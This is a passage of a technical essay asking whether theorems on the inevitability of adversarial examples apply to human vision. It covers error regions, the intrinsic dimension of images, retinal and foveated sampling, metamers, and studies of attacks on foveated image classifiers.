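As far as geometry goes, a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies about 5% of photographs could therefore be safe from changes of 8/255 on nearly 94% of them. A leading robust network of the time failed on 53% under attack. Its ordinary error rate was also higher, at 12.7%, but when Mahloujifar and colleagues matched their region to that rate, the expanded region still covered only 29% of photographs. For digits, they had found a robust network close to the limit, with a failure rate of 10.7% against a limit of 8.3%. That agreement disappeared when the limit was estimated with half-spaces.

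These results allow for human robustness but don't establish it. They prove that a safe error region exists, but they don't prove that a brain or a network could learn a classifier that makes errors only there.

### Errors where people disagree

The safest error region is also an unlikely place for a classifier to make mistakes. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two classes whose inputs form overlapping normal distributions. The 1% region with the smallest expansion is at the far end of one distribution, as distant as possible from the other class. Any sensible classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes in the middle, where the distributions overlap.

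Zhang and Evans therefore limited the search to regions where people's labels are uncertain. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labelled each photograph. To calculate a photograph's uncertainty, they subtracted the share of people who gave the official label from 1, then added the largest share for any other label. The result is 0 if everyone gives the official label. If the official label is "cat", and half say "cat" and half say "dog", it is 1. If everyone agrees on a label other than the official one, it is 2.

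The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher uncertainty than random sets of photographs. When Zhang and Evans required the error region to have uncertainty that high, the estimated limit on robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. They conclude that ambiguous pictures may explain more of the networks' vulnerability than concentration does.

This is probably a better model of human mistakes as well, since people also tend to err on ambiguous pictures. But the new limit, unlike the old one, covers only classifiers whose errors are at least as uncertain as a chosen level, and Zhang and Evans took that level from networks. An observer with a different pattern of mistakes could be more robust.

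### Limits from image generators

Searching for safe regions gives only a lower bound on the highest robustness possible. An upper bound requires a model of the whole distribution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used image generators for this in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, as Fawzi and colleagues had, but gave each class its own generator. The classes can then lie on separate sheets, which is more realistic than a single smooth generator that has to produce images in between cats and dogs.

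Their proof uses the result about half-spaces within each class. If the classifier gets a share μ of a class wrong, and L is again the generator's smoothness constant, then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/L)

of the class lies within ε of an error. The generator needs to be this smooth only near most of its inputs, at a small cost in the guarantee. With an error rate of 5% and ε equal to L, the formula gives 26%, so at most about 74% of pictures are safe. With ε a tenth of L, it gives only 6%.

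Zhang and colleagues used generators trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that robust networks fell far short of the theoretical limit on robustness. But this limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because the generators separate the classes, which then need not touch. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does cover perfect classifiers, because its classes share one hidden space in which every label borders on others. The limit of Zhang and colleagues also applies only to the generators' pictures, which may be less varied than the images used to train them.

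### What collections of photographs leave out

All these estimates come from still pictures that somebody chose to take, generate or keep. A typical photograph in such a collection is labeled and shows one main subject, in focus and well lit. Everyday vision includes glances at bare walls, objects half hidden behind others, blur from movement, dusk and glare. It is also continuous, so each view resembles the one a moment before.

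Greater variety would make the classes larger, but it would lower λ only slowly. If everyday views of seeds doubled the length of the box in every direction, λ would fall by only 0.69. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ would still be 2.2, and the cube theorem would still guarantee nothing up to a mean squared change of 0.71. At 32 by 32, λ would fall to 0.11, and the theorem would begin to give guarantees at an ℓ2 distance of about 10, less than half the distance between two random pictures. Everyday scenes are mostly smooth surfaces, so they are unlikely to come close to filling the cube at fine resolutions.

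It is more doubtful that the classes are separated. People who build image datasets tend to discard pictures that are hard to label, which creates gaps between classes that may not exist in ordinary experience. As a cat walks behind a sofa, or a room darkens, the view changes gradually from an obvious cat to nothing recognisable. Recordings from head-mounted cameras would show how often people see these intermediate views, if researchers also labelled the frames with nothing in particular in view.

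## How many dimensions does retinal input have?

So far, "dimension" has mostly meant the number of values in a picture file. An eye receives light rather than a picture file, so the number depends on where along the visual pathway one counts. Every count is larger than the 150,528 values in a typical test picture. That doesn't necessarily make eyes easier to fool than networks, because many of the extra values nearly repeat their neighbours, and repeated values don't make an observer more vulnerable.

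### From the pupil to the optic nerve

The cornea and lens focus light onto the retina, the layer of light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The image is never perfectly sharp, because light spreads out as it passes through the pupil. This spreading limits how fine a pattern of stripes can reach the retina. If one cycle is a light stripe plus a dark stripe, the limit in cycles per radian is the pupil's width divided by the light's wavelength. For green light and a 2 mm pupil, that is about 63 cycles per degree. A wider pupil raises this limit, but flaws in the cornea and lens then blur the image more.

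The retina samples this image with cones, which serve daylight and colour vision, and rods, which serve vision in dim light. *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990) reports an average of 4.6 million cones across eight retinas, with a range of 4.08 to 5.29 million. A review, *Retinal Organoids and Retinal Prostheses*, puts the number of rods at about 92 million. Webvision, an online reference work on the retina, gives an older figure of 110 to 125 million. With the lower figure for rods, one eye has about 97 million receptors, over 600 times the number of values in a test picture.

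The receptors pass their signals through other cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Webvision lists counts of these fibres from about 565,000 to 1.2 million, so there are on average at least 80 receptors for every fibre. The ratio varies greatly across the retina, and near the centre of gaze there are two ganglion cells for each cone, according to Webvision. Typically, one of the two fires more when the light reaching the cone increases, and the other fires more when it decreases. The second cell adds a value to the list without adding a new way for the image to vary.

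Blur makes neighbouring receptors partly redundant too. At the average peak density of 199,000 cones per square millimetre, neighbouring cones are about 0.0024 mm apart, or 120 per degree of visual angle. Stripes that alternated from one cone to the next would have 60 cycles per degree, and blur through a 2 mm pupil would reduce their contrast to about 1% of its original value. A picture on an ordinary screen therefore cannot vary the input to neighbouring cones independently, the way static varies neighbouring pixels. Natural scenes add redundancy because neighbouring points usually belong to the same surface.

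The number of dimensions matters for theorems that give every possible input equal weight. In a cube with one dimension per receptor, nearly all points would represent patterns that light cannot form on a retina. Dai and Gifford avoid this problem by counting pictures on a monitor, which can display every combination of pixel values.

### Which dimension do the theorems use?

The intrinsic dimension of a set of inputs is the number of independent ways in which they vary, whereas the ambient dimension is the number of values in each input. Photographs of a clock with a single hand may have 150,528 values each, but if only the hand moves, their intrinsic dimension is 1.

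Dai and Gifford use the ambient dimension, as do Pal and colleagues. The ambient dimension doesn't appear in the cube formula of Shafahi and colleagues, but it determines the typical distance between random pictures, which makes the guaranteed change look small. It also affects the density bound. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues depends on the number of hidden variables, which is closer to an intrinsic dimension, and Dohmatob's theorem depends on the noise level σ.

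For the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the two dimensions are effectively the same. Suppose someone added a million coordinates, all zero, to each point. A classifier could ignore them, so the best achievable robustness would still be that of a sphere in 500 dimensions.

### Copied pixels add no vulnerability

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for pictures. They enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε on at least a share p of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε on at least the same share. The converse also holds.

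The proof converts each kind of classifier into the other:

1. Take any classifier of enlarged digits. To use it on an original digit, copy the pixels first. A change of length ε becomes one of length bε, because each altered value now appears b² times.
2. By assumption, some change of length ε fools this combination on a share p of the digits. The enlarged change must therefore fool the classifier of enlarged digits.
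3. For the converse, take any classifier of original digits. To use it on an enlarged digit, average each block first. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε, so a change that fools the combination also fools the original classifier.

Distances between the digits also grow b-fold, so the unavoidable change stays the same relative to them. The mean squared change per value also stays the same. Apart from the limits at black and white, the proof works for any linear enlargement that multiplies all distances by one factor, not just exact copying.

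Ordinary networks became far easier to fool as the digits grew, contrary to this rule. Networks trained to resist attacks did follow it, and the change they could withstand doubled when the width went from 28 to 56 pixels and doubled again at 112. The ordinary networks were therefore fragile because of how they were trained. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the resistant networks were close to the fundamental limit, but the doubling alone doesn't establish this, since networks well short of the limit could scale the same way.

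The same argument applies to receptors that receive the same light. Replacing each receptor with four such receptors doubles the Euclidean distance between any two retinal inputs, but it doesn't make a misleading change to the scene any easier to find.

### Do finer pictures make attacks easier?

Higher-resolution photographs contain new detail as well as near-copies of existing pixels, so the theorem about copying doesn't establish whether they are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with attacks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. They shrank the same large pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 16 networks per collection at each size, covering four designs with and without defences. They concluded that attacks become easier as the dimension rises.

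The table gives the mean squared change per value, in millionths, at which 90% of attacks succeeded. It also gives the equivalent ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the product of that change and the number of values.

| Pictures and network | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, most robust | Change per value | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food, most robust | ℓ2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
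| Vegetable seeds, most robust | Change per value | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Vegetable seeds, most robust | ℓ2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| AI-generated, most robust | Change per value | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| AI-generated, most robust | ℓ2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Food, MobileNet without defences | Change per value | 12.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Food, MobileNet without defences | ℓ2 distance | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

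The change per value fell in every row, while the total distance was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The number of values rises 39-fold between those sizes, so if the total distance had stayed constant, the change per value would have fallen 39-fold. If the extra pixels had been copies and the networks had handled them perfectly, the change per value would have stayed constant and the distance would have grown 6.25-fold. For the food pictures, where the same design was the most robust at every size, the distance grew 2.65-fold. The dip for seeds at 128 pixels coincides with a switch from one design to another.

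More dimensions therefore make attacks easier when the change to the image is measured per value, but not when it is measured as total distance. For pictures shown at a fixed size, the per-value measure is fairer because smaller pixels each cover less of the screen. By that measure, the networks did become easier to fool.

The number of values reaching the network may not be the cause, though. One design used CLIP, which received every picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so its input always had 150,528 values. Without defences, its change per value on the food pictures still fell by a factor of 6.5. A likely reason is that larger pictures let an adversary make finer patterns. In a picture 64 pixels wide, an adversary can make only coarse changes, because resizing spreads each pixel over about 12 pixels of the network's input. But the change per value also fell between 256 and 400 pixels,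 where resizing discards detail, so the resizing method may have contributed.

An eye also has a fixed set of receptors, and its optics limit how fine a useful pattern can be. Capturing 63 cycles per degree takes about 126 pixels per degree, so a picture 10 degrees wide could usefully have about 1,260 pixels a side. An adversary with a finer screen could show a person almost nothing new.

### Counting the ways photographs vary

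Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring pictures. If the radius around a point doubles, the number of neighbours inside it doubles on a line, quadruples on a flat sheet and rises 2^d-fold in d dimensions. Let T_j be the distance from a picture to its jth nearest neighbour. The estimate at that picture, using k neighbours, is

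(k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T_1) + ln(T_k/T_2) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))].

With k between 3 and 20, the overall estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, Pope and colleagues fixed all but 10 of an image generator's 128 hidden variables. The estimates for its pictures settled at about 10.

That check doesn't show that the method would detect thousands of dimensions. The method assumes that pictures are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood, but in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, as they were on the 500-dimensional sphere, so estimates of this kind tend to be too low. The figure of 43 is best read as the number of ways in which photographs vary at the coarse scale visible with about a million examples.

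Pope and colleagues also enlarged generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and networks needed about the same number of examples to tell the breeds apart. They needed more examples when the number of hidden variables used to generate the pictures increased from 16 to 128. The experiment didn't test robustness.

### A long spectrum in the visual cortex

Recordings from the brain, by contrast, seem to indicate thousands of dimensions. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed photographs to awake mice while recording from about 10,000 neurons. The neurons' responses to each photograph define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Principal components are the directions along which these points vary most, in descending order. The variance along the nth component was proportional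 to 1/n, so the hundredth component still had 1% of the variance of the first.

Stringer and colleagues also proved that a much slower decline would make the code unsmooth, so that tiny changes in the input could dominate the response. A model in Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, shows why. The input is a single angle θ, such as the tilt of a line, and the nth pair of neurons responds with

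n^(−α/2)·cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2)·sin(nθ).

The variance of the nth pair then falls as n^(−α). But the higher pairs change faster as the line turns, so the squared distance that a small turn moves the whole response is proportional to the sum of n^(2−α) over all pairs. With unlimited neurons, this sum is finite only if α is above 3. For an input with D independent variables, the threshold is 1 + 2/D, which approaches 1 when D is large. The mouse's exponent of 1 therefore looked like the slowest decline possible for a smooth response.

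The model also removes the apparent conflict between the estimate of 43 and the long spectrum of components, because a small number of underlying variables can produce such a spectrum. The model's input has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet its responses vary in every available direction because the curve they trace keeps bending into new directions.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) revised the mouse result after finding that the original method gave biased estimates when the recordings were noisy. A new method gave an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten or so components and 1.2 for the rest. Capturing 75% of the variance took 357 components on average, compared with 902 under the 1/n rule. The tail exponent of 1.2 is well above the smoothness threshold, which is 1.05 if D is 43. It would fall below the threshold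 only if photographs varied in fewer than ten ways.

Evidence from primates is less precise. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 scenes. The variance in the responses followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, with no sign of a cut-off. Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimension of these responses is "ill-defined", because any estimate depends on how many pictures and recording sites an experiment uses. Their exponent of about 1.6 comes from a different method, so it isn't comparable with the mouse figures.

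Smoothness only partly protects an observer. It ensures that a small enough change in the image has a limited effect on the response, but it doesn't determine how small the change must be. A classifier can also draw a sharp boundary between labels from a smooth code. In the example of the two hemispheres, even if the classifier read each point's coordinates directly, which is as smooth as a code can be, nearly every point would still be close to the equator. An unsmooth code isn't necessarily disastrous either. Tatsukawa and Teramae prove that in their model such a code loses no information about the input, because a decoder can rely on the slowly changing components.

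The inevitability theorems apply to changes measured at the input, whatever happens inside the classifier, so they don't imply that spreading responses over a million dimensions makes a brain more vulnerable.

### Images over time

Counting readings over time multiplies the number of values again. At 50 readings a second from each of 97 million receptors, a second of vision has almost 5 billion values. While the scene and the eye stay still, each receptor's readings are copies of one another apart from noise, so the argument about copied pixels applies. Fifty copies multiply every distance by √50, or about 7, and leave relative vulnerability unchanged.

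Movement makes the readings differ, but usually in simple ways. Three numbers describe how a small eye movement shifts and slightly rotates the image, though whatever comes into view at the edge takes more. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports that 64 dimensions covered 90% of the variation in pixel brightness in a short film of natural scenes, compared with 459 in a short film of static.

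### Faint variations hardly count

The limit that Fawzi and colleagues' theorem puts on the change needed to alter a picture's label depends heavily on the choice of dimension. Suppose a generator has d hidden variables and a smoothness constant of 1, on the scale where a picture's average length is √d. With a thousand equally common classes, at least 98% of its pictures can be moved to another label by a change no larger than 1/√d of a picture's length. A plain grey picture with 150,528 values has a length of 194. For pictures of that length, the limit is about 30 if d is 43, which matches the largest change Gaziv and colleagues used on people, but 0.5 if d is the number of pixel values.

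Neither figure accounts for some variations being much larger than others. Like Dohmatob's σ, the smoothness constant has to be large enough for the direction of greatest variation, so adding faint variations doesn't reduce the guaranteed distance. In a simple generator that adds up independent patterns, the relevant number is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction. This ratio equals the number of directions only if all vary equally.

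The variance of photographs along the nth direction falls roughly as 1/n, as it did for the mouse's responses in the original analysis. For 150,528 directions, the ratio is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/150,528, or about 12.5. With a hundred times as many pixels, it rises only to 17.1. The smoothness constant, which sets the scale of the guaranteed change, falls from 28% to 24% of a picture's typical distance from the average picture. If all directions varied equally, it would fall from 0.26% to 0.026%.

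By this measure, the dimension that matters for an eye is closer to a few dozen than to the number of its receptors. But the largest variation among photographs is roughly in overall brightness, and the theorem's limit covers even a classifier that sorts them by brightness alone. People who tell cats from dogs have to use fainter patterns, so a change smaller than that limit could mislead them, though the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

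## Does foveated sampling take vision outside the theorems?

An eye sees fine detail only with the fovea, a small area of the retina at the centre of gaze, and samples more coarsely towards the edge of view. This foveated sampling does not take vision outside the theorems, even though the eye barely registers many of the pixels that a network reads. The argument has little to do with biology and assumes, for simplicity, that the eye stays fixed on one point of the picture.

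### How quickly sampling gets coarser

In 2014 Andrew Watson published a formula for the density of receptive fields of ganglion cells. A receptive field is the patch of the visual field in which light affects a given cell. Counting these patches is more useful than counting cells at each place on the retina, because the cells that serve the fovea sit off to one side of it. From the centre of gaze outwards towards the temple, the number per square degree at a distance of r degrees is

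33,163 × [0.9851·(1 + r/1.058)⁻² + 0.0149·exp(−r/22.14)].

The last column of the table compares this with a monitor. In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026), observers viewed a screen at 48.5 pixels per degree, or about 2,350 pixels per square degree.

| Distance from centre of gaze | Ganglion cells per square degree | Pixels per ganglion cell |
|---|---|---|
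| 0° | 33,160 | 0.07 |
| 1° | 9,110 | 0.26 |
| 5° | 1,390 | 1.7 |
| 10° | 610 | 3.8 |
| 20° | 280 | 8.3 |

At the centre of the visual field, there are about 14 ganglion cells per pixel. Twenty degrees out, there is only about one cell for every eight pixels, though each cell responds to more than eight because receptive fields overlap. According to *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina*, the share of the primary visual cortex that serves each part of the visual field seems proportional to the density of ganglion cells there.

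### Sampling and then classifying is still classifying

Let s be the step that turns a picture x into a list of retinal signals, and h whatever the brain does with the list to reach a label. The label is then

f(x) = h(s(x)).

This f gives each picture one label, so it divides the cube of images into regions like any other classifier, and the isoperimetric inequalities apply to those regions. The proofs don't depend on whether f has a coarse first stage. A theorem that covers every classifier on images therefore covers this one, provided the theorem's assumptions about the data hold.

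For example, the person in Dai and Gifford's room could stare at a cross in the middle of the monitor for every picture. The table of labels would change, but the theorem would still hold for the new table.

Foveation cannot raise the limit on robustness. A classifier with access to every pixel could blur the picture first and then do anything a foveated observer does with it. Foveated classifiers are therefore a subset of all classifiers, so the most robust foveated classifier cannot be more robust than the most robust classifier overall. A particular foveated network may still be more robust than a particular ordinary one.

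A foveated version of the rule that sorts static by its average brightness would give pixels near the centre more weight than those near the edge. The distance from a picture to the boundary is the gap between its weighted average and 0.5, divided by the ℓ2 length of the list of weights. In static, the typical gap is 0.29 times that length, so the typical distance is 0.29 for any choice of weights, including equal ones.

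The cube theorem gives no guarantee for small changes to photographs, whether the observer's sampling is foveated or even. If human vision lies outside the theorem, the reason is how photographs are distributed among possible images, not foveation.

### What averaging costs an adversary

Coarse sampling does make some changes more expensive. Suppose the eye averages k pixels into one signal, and an adversary wants to shift that signal by r. The changes to the k pixels must add up to kr. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest way to do this is to change every pixel by r, which moves the picture by

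r√k

in ℓ2 distance. Shifting the average of 100 pixels by 0.1 therefore costs 1, whereas shifting a signal that comes from a single pixel costs only 0.1.

Raising 50 of the 100 pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other 50 by 0.1 also moves the picture by 1, but the average stays the same, so the signal doesn't change. Most of a random change cancels out in this way, and on average only one hundredth of its squared length affects the signal. An adversary who knows the sampling can avoid this cancellation, so averaging protects much better against noise than against a chosen change.

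Foveated sampling doesn't increase the change an adversary needs to make at the centre of gaze, where k is 1 on an ordinary screen. An adversary who knows where someone is looking can put the change there. Any increase elsewhere also depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the largest change to any one value, shifting the average by r takes a change of size r, however many pixels are averaged.

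### The same problem at the retina

If an eye discards much of what a screen shows, it may be better to measure changes in the list of retinal signals than on the screen.

Suppose each signal is the average of k pixels, with no overlaps. A screen change of length ε then changes the list of signals by at most ε/√k, so any guarantee about the screen carries over to the retina. Whether the change is still small relative to the typical distance between pictures depends on the pictures. Two random pictures with 150,528 values lie 158 apart, so a change of 1 is 0.6% of the typical distance. With k = 100, the change shrinks to at most 0.1, but the distance between the two lists of averages shrinks to 1.6, because averaging cancels most of the random variation. The change could now be as much as 6% of the typical distance. Between smooth photographs, where neighbouring pixels nearly agree, distances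 shrink only by a factor of √k, so the change is the same fraction of the typical distance as before, as it was with copied pixels.

A theorem could also take the signals at the retina as its inputs and treat every combination of them as possible, but it might then guarantee a change that no display can produce. For example, because the eye blurs fine detail, a screen would need stripes with about 1,000% contrast to produce 10% contrast between neighbouring foveal cones, and contrast cannot exceed 100%.

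To apply the theorem to foveated signals, we can allow only signals that some picture produces and measure each change by the smallest change to the picture that causes it. The distance from a picture to the nearest one with a different label is then exactly what it was on the screen, so the result is the original theorem in different coordinates.

Retinal coordinates are still useful for finding which screen changes matter. *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell* (Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard, 2026) provides open software that calculates how ganglion cells of the most common type, across the whole retina, would respond to a given picture. The model is linear, so standard algebra could separate the changes that these cells register from those that cancel out. The model does not yet include nonlinear responses or timing.

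### Large changes that nobody sees

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart, and they show how much information the eye loses. In the familiar case of colour, a mixture of wavelengths can look the same as a single wavelength because the eye has only three kinds of cone, and many different lights produce the same set of cone responses.

Freeman and Simoncelli made metamers of whole scenes in 2011. They used a model that averages texture features within windows that widen with distance from the centre of gaze, and generated different pictures whose averages all matched. People could not tell the pictures apart even when each window was about half as wide as its distance from the centre of gaze.

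Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, challenged the 2011 figure. People found it harder to tell two generated pictures apart than to tell a generated picture from the original photograph. They also noticed alterations more easily in pictures of scenes than of textures. The relevant comparison for adversarial examples is with the original, so the 2011 figure overstates what an adversary could hide.

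Broderick and colleagues applied both kinds of comparison to simpler features. One of their models averages only brightness, and the other also averages the strength of patterns at four orientations and six levels of fineness. The researchers started from static and adjusted it until its averages matched those of one of 20 greyscale photographs, each 2,600 by 2,048 pixels and about 54 degrees wide on the screen. They matched every pixel exactly within half a degree of the centre.

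Eight observers saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a grey screen, then a second picture in which either the left or the right half had changed, and had to say which half. For brightness, they did no better than chance when a window's width was up to about 1.7% of its distance from the centre. For the strength of patterns, the limit was 6.5%, rising to 25% when both pictures were generated. By the same analysis, the limit for texture is about 12 times that for brightness, or roughly 20%, when one of the pictures is the original.

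The invisible changes were very large. At the limit for brightness, the model keeps about one average for every five pixels, so at least 80% of the independent directions in which a picture can change have no effect on the averages. If the static kept its full strength in those directions, the altered picture would lie about 600 from the photograph in ℓ2 distance, compared with about 940 between two random pictures of the same size. The mean squared change per pixel would be about ten times that of the largest alterations Gaziv and colleagues used, many of which led people to choose a different animal.

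These windows also give an estimate of how much foveation enlarges the change an attack must make to the image. Ten degrees from the centre, a window at the limit for brightness is about eight pixels by four on that monitor. Because the window fades out gradually, shifting its average takes as large a change as shifting an equally weighted average of about 77 pixels, so foveation enlarges the required change by a factor of nine. At 20 degrees the factor is about 18. But a standard test picture of 224 by 224 pixels is usually much smaller than these scenes. If it spans 10 degrees, foveation adds nothing within 2.5 degrees of the centre, and the factor reaches only about three in the corners. Foveation could make a wide scene considerably harder to attack, but it would do little for pictures of the size that researchers normally test.

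Metamers also support the composition argument. If two pictures produce the same retinal signals, no later stage can recover the difference, so h gives both the same label. Later stages discard more information. In *A Foveated Model Of Visual Discrimination Based On Windowed Texture Statistics*, Kurzawski, Broderick and colleagues (2024) found that they had to account for this later loss to predict how well people tell apart pictures whose early signals differ.

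None of this shows that small changes are harmless. A metamer shows that a class region extends far in some directions, while the theorems guarantee a short path out in at least one direction. Both can be true of the same region. Metamers also depend on where the person looks. In the same experiment's example pictures, the alterations became easy to see when someone looked straight at them.

### Networks with foveated inputs

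Researchers have built foveated networks and attacked them. The results concern only those networks and cannot confirm or refute a theorem about all classifiers. They may show whether foveation makes a network harder to fool in practice, but only if the attacker accounted for the sampling when calculating the changes to the image.

In the earliest of these studies, the attacker could only partly account for foveation. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used "foveation" to mean cropping. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool three standard networks, then applied each network to a region around the object instead of the whole picture. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. This happened even when the attack accounted for one crop, because the defender could switch to another.

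That defence works because the system picks a new crop after seeing the attack. The theorems describe fixed classifiers, so they don't apply to such a system unless a fixed rule picks the crop. In that case, an attacker who knows the rule can plan for it.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that resampled each picture densely around a gaze point and sparsely elsewhere, then averaged its scores over five preset gaze points. The attacker knew how the resampling worked and computed gradients through it, usually for five steps. For changes of up to 0.02 per pixel value, the resampling and a second method based on crops at several scales improved accuracy under attack by between 0 and about 30 percentage points. The advantage disappeared for larger changes. On CIFAR-10, every network that hadn't been trained against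 attacks had close to 0% accuracy when changes of up to 0.05 were allowed.

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same resampling with a stronger, 25-step attack and found much less benefit. Their own method adds noise to the picture, then progressively reduces its sharpness and colour with distance from the gaze point. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly. Ecoset contains photographs of 565 kinds of everyday object.

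| Network | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, unaltered | Ecoset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 0.1 | 71.2 | 0.8 |
| Uneven resampling | 67.7 | 2.2 | 71.1 | 4.5 |
| Graded blur | 60.5 | 17.2 | 63.3 | 23.8 |
| No foveation, trained on attacks | 61.3 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 47.5 |

The attack took the blur into account, and the noise was the same for every picture so that it could not interfere with the search for adversarial changes. A model of human gaze chose five gaze points from the unaltered picture, and these stayed fixed during the attack. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an adversary could also shift the gaze points.

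The gain from blurring seems to be real. Shah and Raj also used a statistical method to guarantee, with near certainty, that no change below a given length would alter the answer, and the guaranteed accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. But removing one component at a time showed that the noise during training contributed most, followed by the graded blur. Blurring the whole picture evenly helped very little. The network without foveation, trained directly on attacks, was about twice as robust, so foveation is neither necessary for robustness nor the most effective way to get it.

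Other tests used attackers who knew less. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) reports that two systems that process an image in several glimpses resisted changes designed on other networks. The attacker never used the systems' own sampling, so the result shows only that such changes transfer poorly to these systems.

A more recent design leaves out parts of the picture altogether. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) built a network that divides a picture into patches, represents each at three scales, and processes only the patches it selects at each stage. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it against 12 attacks and random noise. The second column of figures below averages all 13 tests. The third gives the result for the most damaging attack among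 those limited to changes of 8/255 per value.

| Network | Unaltered | Average of 13 tests | Most damaging attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 26.3% | 0.9% |
| Three scales, all patches | 84.5% | 32.5% | 2.5% |
| Three scales, target of half the patches | 81.9% | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| Three scales, target of a fifth of the patches | 75.4% | 45.9% | 16.6% |

An adversary needs only one attack to succeed, so the last column is the better guide, and it shows little benefit until the network ignores most of the picture. Even the 16.6% is probably too high. Against that network, one of the ten-step attacks left accuracy at 46.7%, while a one-step attack with the same limit brought it down to 32.0%. Ten steps should do at least as well as one, so the ten-step attack evidently missed changes that would have fooled the network. This is probably because the network either selects a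 patch or doesn't, so an attack has no gradient to follow towards a different selection. Akkaya and colleagues used a smooth approximation of this all-or-nothing choice to train the network, but they attacked the network as it works in use, without giving the attacker that approximation.

They also acknowledge that their network is only loosely modelled on an eye, since it represents every part of the picture at the same three scales, and resolution does not fall with distance from a gaze point. *FOVI* (2026) comes closer by sampling pictures according to a mathematical model of how the retina maps onto the visual cortex. Its networks with an intermediate degree of foveation classified images better than matched networks with even sampling. Attacks that follow gradients through a sensor like this one, with gaze fixed and no noise in training, would isolate the effect of uneven sampling better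 than any of the attacks above.

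## What counts as an error when the observer is noisy?

We can apply the theorems about error regions to a person only if we know the right labels and the person gets the same pictures wrong every time. Neither condition fully holds for people.

### Who decides the right label?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume each picture has exactly one true label, which they say may reflect how a person would classify it. If that person is also the observer being tested, there are no errors, and the theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Dohmatob don't apply.

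The object in front of the camera could determine the label instead. Humans can then be wrong, and researchers have measured how often on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, quote an error rate of 5.1% for humans and 3.57% for a leading network of the time, counting an answer as correct if any of five guesses matched the true label. According to *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), researchers widely use the 5.1% as the measure of human performance. The theorems allow only one guess, which can only raise the error rate. Dodge and Karam's own volunteers, who had to tell apart ten breeds of dog with labelled examples on the screen, correctly identified 92.9% of undistorted pictures.

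An error rate of 5.1% is more than enough for the theorems. On the 500-dimensional sphere of Gilmer and colleagues, it would put the average point within about 0.07 of an error. But people probably make many of their errors on ImageNet because they don't know the names of the categories. If someone has never heard of an Eskimo dog, their error region contains nearly every picture of one. To move a photograph of a teapot into that part of the region, an adversary would have to turn it into a picture of an Eskimo dog, which the person would fail to name. Under the error-region definition, the adversary would have succeeded, even though the person saw the picture clearly.

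No camera took the altered picture, so we can't settle its label by checking what object was photographed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an altered picture keeps the label of the original. That is reasonable for added grain, but not for strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Even an unaltered picture can lack a single true label. For example, a blurred picture 32 pixels wide might have come from a cat or a small dog.

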